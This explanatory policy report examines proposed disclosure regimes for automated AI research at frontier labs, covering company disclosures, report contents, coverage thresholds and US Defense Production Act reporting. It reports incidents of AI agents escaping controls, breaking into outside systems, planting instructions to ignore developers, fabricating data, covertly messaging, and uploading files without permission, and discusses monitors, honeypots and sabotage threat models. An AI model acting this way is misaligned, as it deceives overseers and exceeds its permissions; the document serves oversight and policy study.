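# Proposed disclosure and reporting regimes for internal automated AI research

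## Automated AI research and what outsiders are told about it

Automated AI research and development (R&D) is AI R&D that AI systems do themselves, from writing code and running experiments to choosing what to try next. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now use it every day. Much of it runs on their own machines, with models that outsiders can't use yet, so governments and the public know mainly what the companies choose to tell them. A reporting regime would instead set rules for what companies must report, to whom, and when.

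### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company wants its next model to do better at long programming jobs. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor, reviews records of earlier attempts and finds that the current model often stops after a failed test. It proposes training on more examples of recovery from failure, then writes code to generate these examples and filter out the bad ones. It launches two small training runs that are identical except for the new data and compares the resulting models. It repeats the comparison at a larger size to see whether the gain holds, and writes up the result. If staff accept the change, it goes into the next big training run, and the model from that run does the agent's job in the next round.

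Every step in this process exists in some form, but some are much more developed than others, and coding is the most developed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figures showing that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They estimate that the best systems can do research tasks that take human experts hours to days. The same systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. As far as outsiders can tell, humans still choose the direction of research. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the policy research institute RAND, found no disclosed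 system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can also use the model. Staff can use a new model for research as soon as training has produced a usable version, while customers wait for safety tests and a decision to sell. A company with a strong research model also has a reason to use it before its rivals can. The wait for customers can last months. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR traced the company's recent acceleration to unreleased models, three of which had finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October.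 The oldest of those had therefore gone unreleased for at least three months.

Someone who tracks only released models will tend to underestimate how fast a company is progressing. On Anthropic's benchmark index, METR measured progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to having counted models not yet on the market. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, which has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

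Chan and colleagues argue that models that build better models could compress years of progress into months, and they cite estimates in which growth in AI research labour exceeds diminishing returns. But limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can last three months or more could each keep progress close to its current pace.

### What the companies volunteer

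Anthropic published the most detailed figure so far on 17 September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale as running from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

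To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 nodes at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then examined how staff carried out each task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic's product therefore graded its own contribution. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this among the difficulties that Anthropic acknowledged, along with the lack of any standard method.

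The index has another weakness, which would remain even with impartial graders. If over 90% of the work is at AL3 or higher and 26% is at AL4, then roughly two thirds is at AL3, one level below "leads". A small change in how closely staff direct the model, or in how the grader interprets the word "close", could move much of that work to AL4 at once. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably real and large, but the exact rate is less certain than the direction.

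The share of tasks automated also does not show how fast research is moving. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Staff who answered informal Slack polls estimated that they were around 12 times as productive with the newest model as they would be without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain on one task does not produce an equal gain for the whole company.

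Anthropic released some operating figures along with the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked their actions before they were carried out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A later check flagged some 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reader. In one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D.

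OpenAI's disclosure came a day earlier and concerned misbehaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had escaped their controls and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and critics then faulted the company for slow disclosure of this and other episodes. On 16 September it released OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six earlier incidents. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, go through the cases:

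- An unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- Models in training hid mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code repositories for leaked access keys, and later fabricated earnings figures that it could not find.
- Models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting sites without asking the user.
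- Models used an internal software repository as a message board between training samples that were supposed to be separate.
- A group of agents put a workbook on public hosting sites despite an instruction to use only local files.

All six happened during training or evaluation, where no customer could have noticed them. The earliest was in October 2025, so the public learned of it about eleven months later.

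Under the framework, any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether it warrants publication. An employee they overrule can go to senior leadership. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that it set no timetable for complex cases. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI as saying that the Hugging Face break-in would have been a complex case, so the framework would have set no deadline for disclosing the gravest incident so far. OpenAI also cautioned that the six reports do not cover all known cases or indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

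### Where voluntary disclosure falls short

These disclosures can't be compared with each other. Anthropic gives a percentage of tasks. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, according to a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues. Companies also define the end point differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that some use "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI feeds into a better model, and others only when no human takes part. Loose terms also let figures change as people repeat them. Scripps News, a broadcaster, took the share of R&D computing power that Anthropic uses for safety work and reported it as the share of all its computing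 power used for "safety monitoring".

The companies also decide when to publish. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly but has named no dates. OpenAI calls its framework voluntary and a work in progress. Neither company is required to publish a second report, and either could stop after a bad quarter, a stock-market listing or a change of leadership.

Outside checking does happen, but on the company's terms. Anthropic invited METR to work there and could strike any non-public information from the text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying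 that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the cuts leave readers to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

METR's access revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on its own models, which no outsider could have found. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that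 they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. None of this makes the public version false, but it gave readers more confidence that the speed-up was below two than the company had in private.

A month after the September disclosures, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting "from frontier labs to leading hardware vendors" on three quantities: the share of research that is automated, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. (The quoted phrase may mean that chip makers receive no such reports, or that they also file none.) Anthropic's index covers the first quantity for one company. In January, CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, had described the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information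 from companies". The newer releases disclose more but still leave gaps. California, New York and the European Union have made rules for advanced AI, but Chan and colleagues judge that the existing mandatory frameworks either cover internal research too thinly or don't specify the indicators a company must report.

### The parts of a reporting regime

Anyone designing a mandatory system has to settle eight matters. These were also settled in the two September disclosures, mostly by the company itself.

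| Part | What the designer must decide | Anthropic's index | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Which facts go into a report | Automation levels, agent numbers, monitoring, computing power for safety | Individual cases of misalignment |
| Coverage | Which companies must file | Anthropic alone | OpenAI alone |
| Legal power | Which law lets a government demand the report | None | None |
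| Timing | When a report falls due | "Regularly", with no dates | Six or twelve business days; open-ended for complex cases |
| Recipient | Who receives it | The public | The public; a channel to the US government is in preparation |
| Accuracy | What deters or catches a false report | Claude's ratings; outside evaluators to come | Staff review, with appeal to senior leadership |
| Secrecy | How to protect sensitive details | Anthropic leaves out what it wishes | OpenAI can delay details for security or legal reasons |
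| Publication | How much of a filing the public sees | Whatever Anthropic posts | Whatever OpenAI posts |

Reporting duties usually apply only to "covered developers", companies above a certain size as measured by computing power, spending or revenue. A threshold that includes only the largest companies spares small ones the work of reporting, but it may miss a smaller company whose models do research unusually well.

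A company can report information without making it public only if someone else receives the report. A confidential report goes to a government body that may read it but must not publish it. Public disclosure makes information available to anyone, whether the company or the government publishes it. Much of what Anthropic cut from METR's text could go into a confidential report, because competitors would not see it as long as the agency kept it secret. The public would then depend on officials to draw the right conclusions, much as it now depends on METR. Most serious designs combine the two forms. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is one of several attempts to design such a system specifically for research automation.

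A regime can also combine periodic and event-triggered reports. A periodic report is due on fixed dates, such as every quarter. An event-triggered report is due within a set time after a defined event, such as an incident or a material change. A material change here means a shift in the automation of a company's research large enough to require a filing before the next periodic report. Both kinds of report are meant to shorten the reporting delay, the time between a change inside the company and the recipient learning of it. A yearly report filed in February 2026 would have put Claude's leading share at under 1%. By August the share was 26%, and the next report would still have been six months away. An event-triggered report avoids this wait, but it depends on someone inside the company deciding that an event has occurred. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German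 wiki. Company officials knew but did not disclose it, and OpenAI later said the episode had not amounted to a security incident.

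## What a report would contain and which companies would file it

Laws in California and New York require large developers to send regulators regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the companies decide most of what goes into them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues try to specify the contents with fifteen questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They count a model as internally deployed only if it does work that shapes the company's research or infrastructure.

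### The four categories

**Capabilities.** A company would report, among other things, what share of its internal inference runs on internally deployed models. Inference means running a trained model. If the share rose each quarter, a regulator could infer that research was moving to AI systems. Rivals could also use the figure to infer how the company divides up its machines, and other answers in this category might reveal a new model well before its release. Charnock and colleagues also worry that rivals who saw a large shift would speed up their own automation. They propose publishing only a normalised or high-level figure and giving the details to regulators, or to outside evaluators under non-disclosure agreements.

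The question is worded too loosely for anyone to compare two companies' answers. By the paper's definition, a publicly sold model counts as internally deployed if it does research work, but the discussion of this question contrasts internally deployed models with "public models". Suppose 70% of a company's internal inference is research on a released model, 20% is research on an unreleased model, and 10% is office chores. The answer is 90% under the definition, but 20% if public models are excluded. Under the paper's proposal, the answer is also an average over the month before publication, so a company that files every 90 days would leave about two thirds of the period unmeasured.

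**Usage.** The most useful question about usage is what share of changes to the training pipeline (the code and data that produce the next model) human experts review, and how they review them. If the share is low, a regulator could infer that a mistake or an act of sabotage by one model might pass unnoticed into its successor. A rival would learn more from the surrounding detail, such as which stages of training the reporting company has handed to AI. The paper therefore proposes that companies publish a general description and give the specifics to trusted third parties. It acknowledges that regulators may still find the practices alarming, but alerting regulators to such practices is part of the report's purpose.

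**Safety mitigations.** Companies would describe their safeguards and how they have tested them, for instance by prompting a model to fool its own monitors. The test results would help a regulator judge whether the safeguards work, since they often have weaknesses. For example, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities. Disclosure could let a rival copy a useful monitoring method, which would do little harm. The bigger danger is that an attacker or a misaligned model learns where the weaknesses are. Charnock and colleagues therefore say that companies can usually describe alignment training in public but should send details of specific safeguards to trusted parties through secure channels.

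**Governance.** One question is roughly how many employees can use the internal models and how senior they are. A regulator could use the answers to judge the risk from insiders and see whether a handful of people control a very powerful system. If the answers were public, a rival might guess from a sudden jump in access that a new model had gone into wide use. Having to publish its failings also gives a company a reason not to look for them. The authors suggest publishing summaries and reviewing anything embarrassing confidentially.

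The paper recommends four questions for companies that won't answer all fifteen: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards exist, and how much of the training pipeline human experts review. These are sensible choices for safety, but only the last requires a number. A government that received only these four answers would learn a good deal about a company's precautions but little about how quickly AI was taking over its research.

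### A report built as an argument

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose that each company write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe to use. The company would address two threats separately. The first is AI misbehaviour, in which a model does harm on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor or copying itself to computers outside the company. The second is an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model.

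For both threats the company asks a detective's questions about means, motive and opportunity. In the case of AI misbehaviour:

- Evidence about means includes benchmark scores, the share of the company's own software tasks that the model can complete, and how well it can hide its reasoning.
- Evidence about motive comes from "honeypot" tests, in which a model appears to have an unwatched chance to misbehave, and from records of real misconduct.
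- Evidence about opportunity covers the model's permissions, how much of its code goes into use without human review, and what fraction of known bad actions the monitors catch.

For insiders, means depends on how much more the internal model helps with, say, a biological weapon than public models do. Motive covers background checks and the number of staff the company has flagged. Opportunity covers how many people hold each level of access, including access to "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety filters. The guide would put all of the insider material in a confidential annex, since a list of controls would also show people what they need to get around. It also advises companies to consider, when they redact the public summary, that a misbehaving AI might read it.

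The argument that "the model isn't capable of this" gets weaker with every new model. "The model would get caught" holds only as long as the company keeps testing its controls by attacking them and the controls keep working. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect "the model wouldn't want to" to become the most important argument in the long run. It is also the hardest to support, because models sometimes behave well only in situations they identify as tests, so safety cases are likely to rely increasingly on their weakest evidence.

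Under the guide's safety standard, a company need only show that its internal use of AI adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This avoids blaming the company for dangers that already exist, but its weakness is that the standard loosens as public models become more dangerous. If public models become better at helping with cyberattacks, an internal model that failed the comparison last year could pass this year without becoming any safer.

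### Measurements and judgements

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a report made mostly of measurements. They list 14, from staff surveys to the share of research spending that goes on computing, and rate how sensitive each would be. For confidential reports to governments, they favour four: how much AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert research, how the company divides its computing power, and computing's share of research spending. They rate all four as at least moderately sensitive, so companies are unlikely to publish them voluntarily.

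Measurements let an official follow trends and, if companies count in the same way, compare them. Looking at several measurements together can also reveal problems that no single figure would, such as AI taking part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI-written work.

But most of these figures describe automation that has already happened, and they can badly understate the effect of the next step. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours of human work, and AI cuts 90 of those hours to almost nothing, leaving a cycle of about 10 hours. If AI then takes over half of the remaining work, the automated share rises only from 90% to 95%, but the cycle time halves to about 5 hours. Some measures can even move in the wrong direction. A company may hire more researchers as automation advances, because each one becomes more valuable until the last human tasks disappear.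 Chan, Padarath and colleagues also warn that a company's written list of AI permissions may not match what staff allow in practice.

A report of judgements, such as a safety case, explains the company's reasoning to officials. It identifies the safeguards the company relies on and, if the company follows the guide, includes the best arguments against its own conclusion. It can also cover factors that nobody yet knows how to measure. Its weakness is that the writer decides what "acceptably low risk" means, so two companies with identical evidence can reach opposite conclusions. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report showed how much can depend on wording.

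Neither kind of report is adequate alone, and simply combining them would not help much. It would be better to require the company to name, for each claim in its safety case, the measurement that would overturn it. If the company argues that people would catch sabotage of the training pipeline, it should report the share of changes that people review and how low that share could fall before the argument fails.

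### Which companies would have to file

A reporting law also needs a test for which companies must file. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of the thresholds written for AI by January 2025 used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

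Training compute is a popular reporting threshold for good reasons. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that it closely tracks capability among models of a given type, that companies can measure it fairly easily, and that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. It also works before a model exists, because a company knows roughly how much compute it plans to use.

Training compute has since become a weaker predictor of capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models of this kind perform better when they have more time to reason about a question, and that reasoning happens after training. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (2026), a model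 trained with 10²⁴ operations matches one trained with 10²⁶ by making repeated attempts and reasoning for longer. In that case, a company could cut its training compute a hundredfold and fall outside the regime without losing capability.

Automated research makes this worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a covered model that discovers a much more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a successor below the compute threshold. A reporting regime for automated research ought to cover the successor, but a compute test would miss it unless the law also counted the original model's compute. Someone would have to decide how far back to count and how much credit for the discovery belongs to humans.

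It is debatable what the count should include, such as failed runs or the computing that one model uses to write training data for another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that rules that exclude discarded branches of development would let companies hide much of their work. *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that better algorithms let dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold, while cheaper chips push more companies above it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the European Commission can change its threshold by delegated act, without a new law, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

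Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI R&D in the past calendar year or plans to in the current one. Spending is a good test for internal research because a company has to pay for the research whether or not it releases anything. A company might split itself up to keep each part below $1 billion, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and an attempt would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. The definition of advanced AI R&D may be a bigger problem. It covers work on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a company that trained a system purely to do AI research could claim to fall outside it. The rule would also miss a developer that reached the frontier while spending less than the threshold.

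Revenue is the easiest of the three to audit but the least suited to the purpose, because it measures sales, and a laboratory can operate on investors' money for years while its models improve each other. A revenue test alone would also cover large firms that train no AI, so lawmakers have to combine it with another test. California does this, using revenue to identify the "large" developers that have the most duties.

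Two invented companies show how the tests differ. Larkmoor releases nothing. Its biggest training run used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and it spends $3 billion a year on AI R&D and has no revenue. Corrie Labs trains efficiently. Its biggest run used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and it spends $600 million a year on AI R&D and has $900 million in revenue. The $500 million revenue threshold in the table is illustrative.

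| Test | Larkmoor (invented) | Corrie Labs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ | Covered | Missed |
| Training compute above 10²⁵ | Covered | Covered |
| AI R&D spending above $1 billion | Covered | Missed |
| Revenue above $500 million | Missed | Covered |
| Compute above 10²⁶ **and** revenue above $500 million | Missed | Missed |
| Compute above 10²⁵ **or** spending above $1 billion | Covered | Covered |

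The biggest problem is requiring a company to meet both tests, because failing either one exempts it. That makes sense if the aim is to spare small firms, but it also exempts a well-funded company that uses its models only internally, the kind of company outsiders know least about. For reports on internal research, spending looks like the best main test, with compute as an alternative, so that meeting either would require a company to file. This would still miss a company that trained its models with fewer than 10²⁵ operations and spent less than $1 billion. A direct test of capability could in principle cover such a company, but officials can't test a model they don't know exists.

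### An invented filing

Suppose Larkmoor does have to file. Everything in this confidential quarterly report is invented.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of R&D spending | 71% | 78% |
| Share of computing costs spent on running AI research agents | 12% | 27% |
| Median time an agent works without human direction | 40 minutes | 6 hours |
| Changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviewed | 88% | 54% |
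| Confirmed attempts by AI systems to subvert research | 3 | 11 |
| Planted bad actions that the monitors caught | 91% | 90% |

Larkmoor adds one judgement: the risk from internal use remains low, because staff review changes to the training pipeline and monitors catch most misconduct.

An official could safely conclude that, if the figures are true, Larkmoor has handed much more of its research to AI. The figures for agent computing, time without direction and human review all point the same way, and each has different weaknesses. (The question about internally deployed models' share of inference would have been useless here. A company with no public models would answer something close to 100% every quarter.)

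The first two rows are more informative together. If staff and other costs stayed flat, the computing bill must have grown by about 45% for computing's share of spending to rise from 71% to 78%. Spending on agents would then have more than tripled and accounted for about 60% of the increase, so one large training run can't explain all of it.

The official could also see that half of Larkmoor's safety argument has weakened, because the share of pipeline changes made without expert review rose from 12% last quarter to 46% this quarter. The official can't tell why from these percentages alone. If there were 2,000 changes in each quarter, the number that experts reviewed fell from 1,760 to 1,080, which means Larkmoor cut back on checking. If the number of changes grew from 2,000 to 5,000, experts reviewed 2,700 this quarter, up from 1,760, but the number of changes grew faster. In the first case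 Larkmoor may need to restore a rule that it relaxed, and in the second it may have to slow its agents down.

The rise from 3 incidents to 11 is probably the least informative line in the table, though it looks the most alarming. On the same assumption about costs, spending on agents grew about 3.3 times and incidents about 3.7 times, so heavier use could explain nearly all of the increase. With counts this small, the remaining difference could easily be chance. The 90% catch rate doesn't imply that only one or two attempts went unnoticed, because the testers planted those bad actions, and a model that is trying to hide may be much harder to catch.

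The filing doesn't show whether Larkmoor's models are improving faster, because agents can use three times as much computing on experiments that fail. To find out, the official would have to ask how much computing Larkmoor needs now, and needed a year ago, to reach the same score on the same test.

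## Quarterly reports under the US Defense Production Act

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, ordered AI companies to answer questions about models they were still developing. Eight months later, it proposed making this reporting quarterly. No other federal plan has come as close to requiring a filing like Larkmoor's. BIS needed no new law because it used a power that Congress had granted in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

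### The power to survey industry

To support national defence, the Act lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other orders, and use loans, purchases and subsidies to increase the supply of critical goods. The first Trump and Biden administrations both used these powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials need to know what industry can produce to use these powers well, so the Act also lets the president demand information.

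That power is in section 705. The president may require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony from any person, as far as is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. The section expressly allows him to use this power to study how well US industry can support national defence. A 2012 executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS. BIS surveys usually ask the companies in one industry about matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and research, often because the Defense Department or another agency wants the information.

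### Executive Order 14110 and the first survey

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data that have at least tens of billions of parameters and could be very good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its examples was a model that could evade human control through deception. The order also required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

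Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that these duties might not affect most AI systems, since they covered only models that both posed a serious risk and met technical conditions.

BIS sent its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. BIS later confirmed the survey's date and purpose, but not how many companies received it or what they answered. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the survey, the only trial of the method, produced anything useful.

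### The rule proposed in September 2024

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Either of two activities would have triggered a report:

- training any AI model in a run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and internal networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

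(BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a threshold of 10²³ operations.)

A cluster running at full speed at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10²⁶ operations that make a training run reportable. Real training is slower than the theoretical maximum, but anyone with such a cluster could still complete a reportable run fairly quickly. A company with a smaller cluster could take months over the same run and would have to report the run instead of the cluster.

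The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. It had no revenue test, so the hypothetical company Larkmoor would have had to file despite having no sales. Corrie Labs would not have had to file unless it had acquired a large enough cluster. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) questioned whether to use computing thresholds at all.

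Suppose Larkmoor is planning in April to start its big run in August. By 15 April it emails BIS a notification covering everything planned until 15 October. BIS then sends questions, which Larkmoor has 30 calendar days to answer. It has 14 days to resubmit any answer BIS finds incomplete. If BIS asks for clarification, Larkmoor has seven days to respond, though it can request more time. If BIS takes a week to send its first questions and another week to read the answers, the exchange ends by about 5 June, two months before training begins. But BIS set deadlines only for the companies, so its own steps could have taken much longer.

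Further notifications would have been due on 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, and could then have stopped until it had something to report.

The six-month window is the best feature of the design because, unlike a duty that starts when a company releases a model, it can give BIS advance warning of training runs. If the runs behind Anthropic's three unreleased models were above the threshold and the company had planned them far enough ahead, BIS would have learned of all three before training ended, and perhaps before it began.

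BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on their answers. With 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or roughly two weeks' work for one person. Larkmoor could probably fill in a table of measurements in that time, but it could not write a serious safety case, so BIS either expected short answers or underestimated the work.

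### What BIS would have learned about automated research

BIS would have had to ask about four topics:

- current and planned work on dual-use foundation models, including how the company protects the training process against "sophisticated threats"
- who owns and holds the model weights (the trained parameters), and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and the company's safety measures in response
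- other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities and risks that raise national security concerns.

None of these topics mentions the use of AI to do research. But BIS wrote that its questions "may not be limited to" them, and the fourth is very broad. So how much BIS learned would have depended on the questions officials chose to send.

| Question about automated research | Would BIS have asked? |
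|---|---|
| Which very large training runs does the company plan? | Yes, starting with the notification |
| How does it protect the training process? | Yes, though it is unclear whether "threats" includes the company's own AI agents |
| Did tests find that a model could deceive its overseers or copy itself? | Yes, if the company had run such tests |
| Has a model tried to subvert real research? | Only if officials used the fourth topic to ask |
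| What share of changes to the training pipeline do human experts review? | Only if officials asked, perhaps as a question about protecting training |
| What share of research does AI lead? | Only if officials asked |
| How much computing power goes to research agents? | Only if officials asked |

BIS would have received a good deal of information about the models and their security, but perhaps nothing about how much research the models were doing. None of the six rows in Larkmoor's hypothetical filing was certain to appear in the reports. The rows on subversion attempts and the monitors' catch rate were the most likely to appear, because both bear directly on safety.

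Extra questions could fix this. The trigger would be harder to fix because it depends on training, while much of automated research consists of running models that a company has already trained. Suppose Larkmoor completes its big run and then spends a year having the new model conduct 5,000 experiments, each of which trains a small model with 10²³ operations. Together the experiments use 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold, but no single experiment comes close to it. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, and it gave no rule for adding separate runs together. The computing used to run the new model wouldn't count at all, because it isn't training.

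If Larkmoor acquired no new cluster that year, it could arguably tell BIS every quarter that it had no applicable activities. The text of the rule required only a statement that no new run or cluster had crossed a threshold. BIS's introduction to the rule described a somewhat wider duty, under which companies would also report changes to earlier filings.

As with Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, a model trained purely for AI research could fall outside the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Its developer would have had to notify BIS of any run above 10²⁶ operations, but could then have argued that the first three topics did not apply because they dealt only with dual-use foundation models.

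A better version would keep the forward-looking notification and add a second trigger, such as spending on AI R&D or on the computing used by research agents. It would also include the questions about automation in the rule itself. If BIS sends the questions only in private letters, the public can't tell whether officials asked them.

### Defence supply or continuing oversight?

Critics can argue that Congress wrote the Act to keep the country supplied in an emergency, while section 4.2 used it to supervise an industry. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, noted that the order's testing and reporting duties drew on a Cold War law for ensuring the nation's defence, although the concerns behind the order included algorithmic discrimination and job losses.

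The purpose of section 705 strengthens the objection. The section lets the president collect information to administer the rest of the Act, which is mostly about contracts, loans and production. An ordinary survey of microchip makers, for example, helps officials decide whether the country needs more chips. A requirement with no end date to report every quarter on how a company tests its product for dangerous abilities looks more like something a safety regulator would impose, and Congress usually creates such regulators explicitly.

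BIS replied by connecting each topic to defence supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI and will need dual-use models to stay competitive, so the government must know who is building these models and whether to encourage more development. BIS said it needed to ask about safety tests because soldiers can't rely on equipment that behaves unpredictably, and about cybersecurity because a model is useless if an enemy can disable or manipulate it. It added that adversaries might use these models to develop weapons, and that the defence industry has to be ready for that. BIS said the expected advances required an "ongoing assessment" rather than a single study.

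The wording of the Act mostly favours BIS. Section 705 allows the president to require "reports" from "any person", sets no limit on how often they can be required, and lists industry studies as one example of what the power includes. BIS has a strong case for requiring reports that count developers and clusters, and a reasonable one for reports on reliability tests. Its case is weakest for reports on misuse by adversaries, because the connection to supplying anything is weak.

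A survey of automated research would probably follow the same pattern. Officials could easily defend asking whether AI agents might have planted a flaw in a model that the military will buy. They could also defend asking how fast US companies are improving their models, because the Act links industrial competitiveness to defence. Asking whether a company is losing control of its own research would be harder to justify, because the concern is public safety and the company may sell nothing to the military.

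Officials might have a better argument on that question than any BIS made. The part of the definition of national defence that BIS quoted includes homeland security. The rest, given in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". If research agents can break into outside computer systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the government could plausibly describe a report on them as protection of critical infrastructure. A court might still find this a stretch. The end of Biden's order removed the immediate need to settle the question, but any new scheme under the Act would raise it again.

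### A small fine and a strong secrecy clause

The maximum fine for failing to comply with a demand for information under the Act is $10,000. Larkmoor spends $3 billion a year on AI R&D, so the fine equals less than two minutes of that spending. H.R. 7688, the bill that the briefing describes, would raise the maximum to $100,000, or about 18 minutes of spending. Neither amount would deter a company that badly wanted to keep something secret, though it might still comply because it wants government contracts or because a public fight with the Commerce Department would look bad.

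The secrecy clause, which is more useful, bars officials from publishing or disclosing what they collect unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. BIS said it would treat everything submitted under the rule as confidential. The maximum fine for violating the clause is also $10,000, which H.R. 7688 would raise to $100,000.

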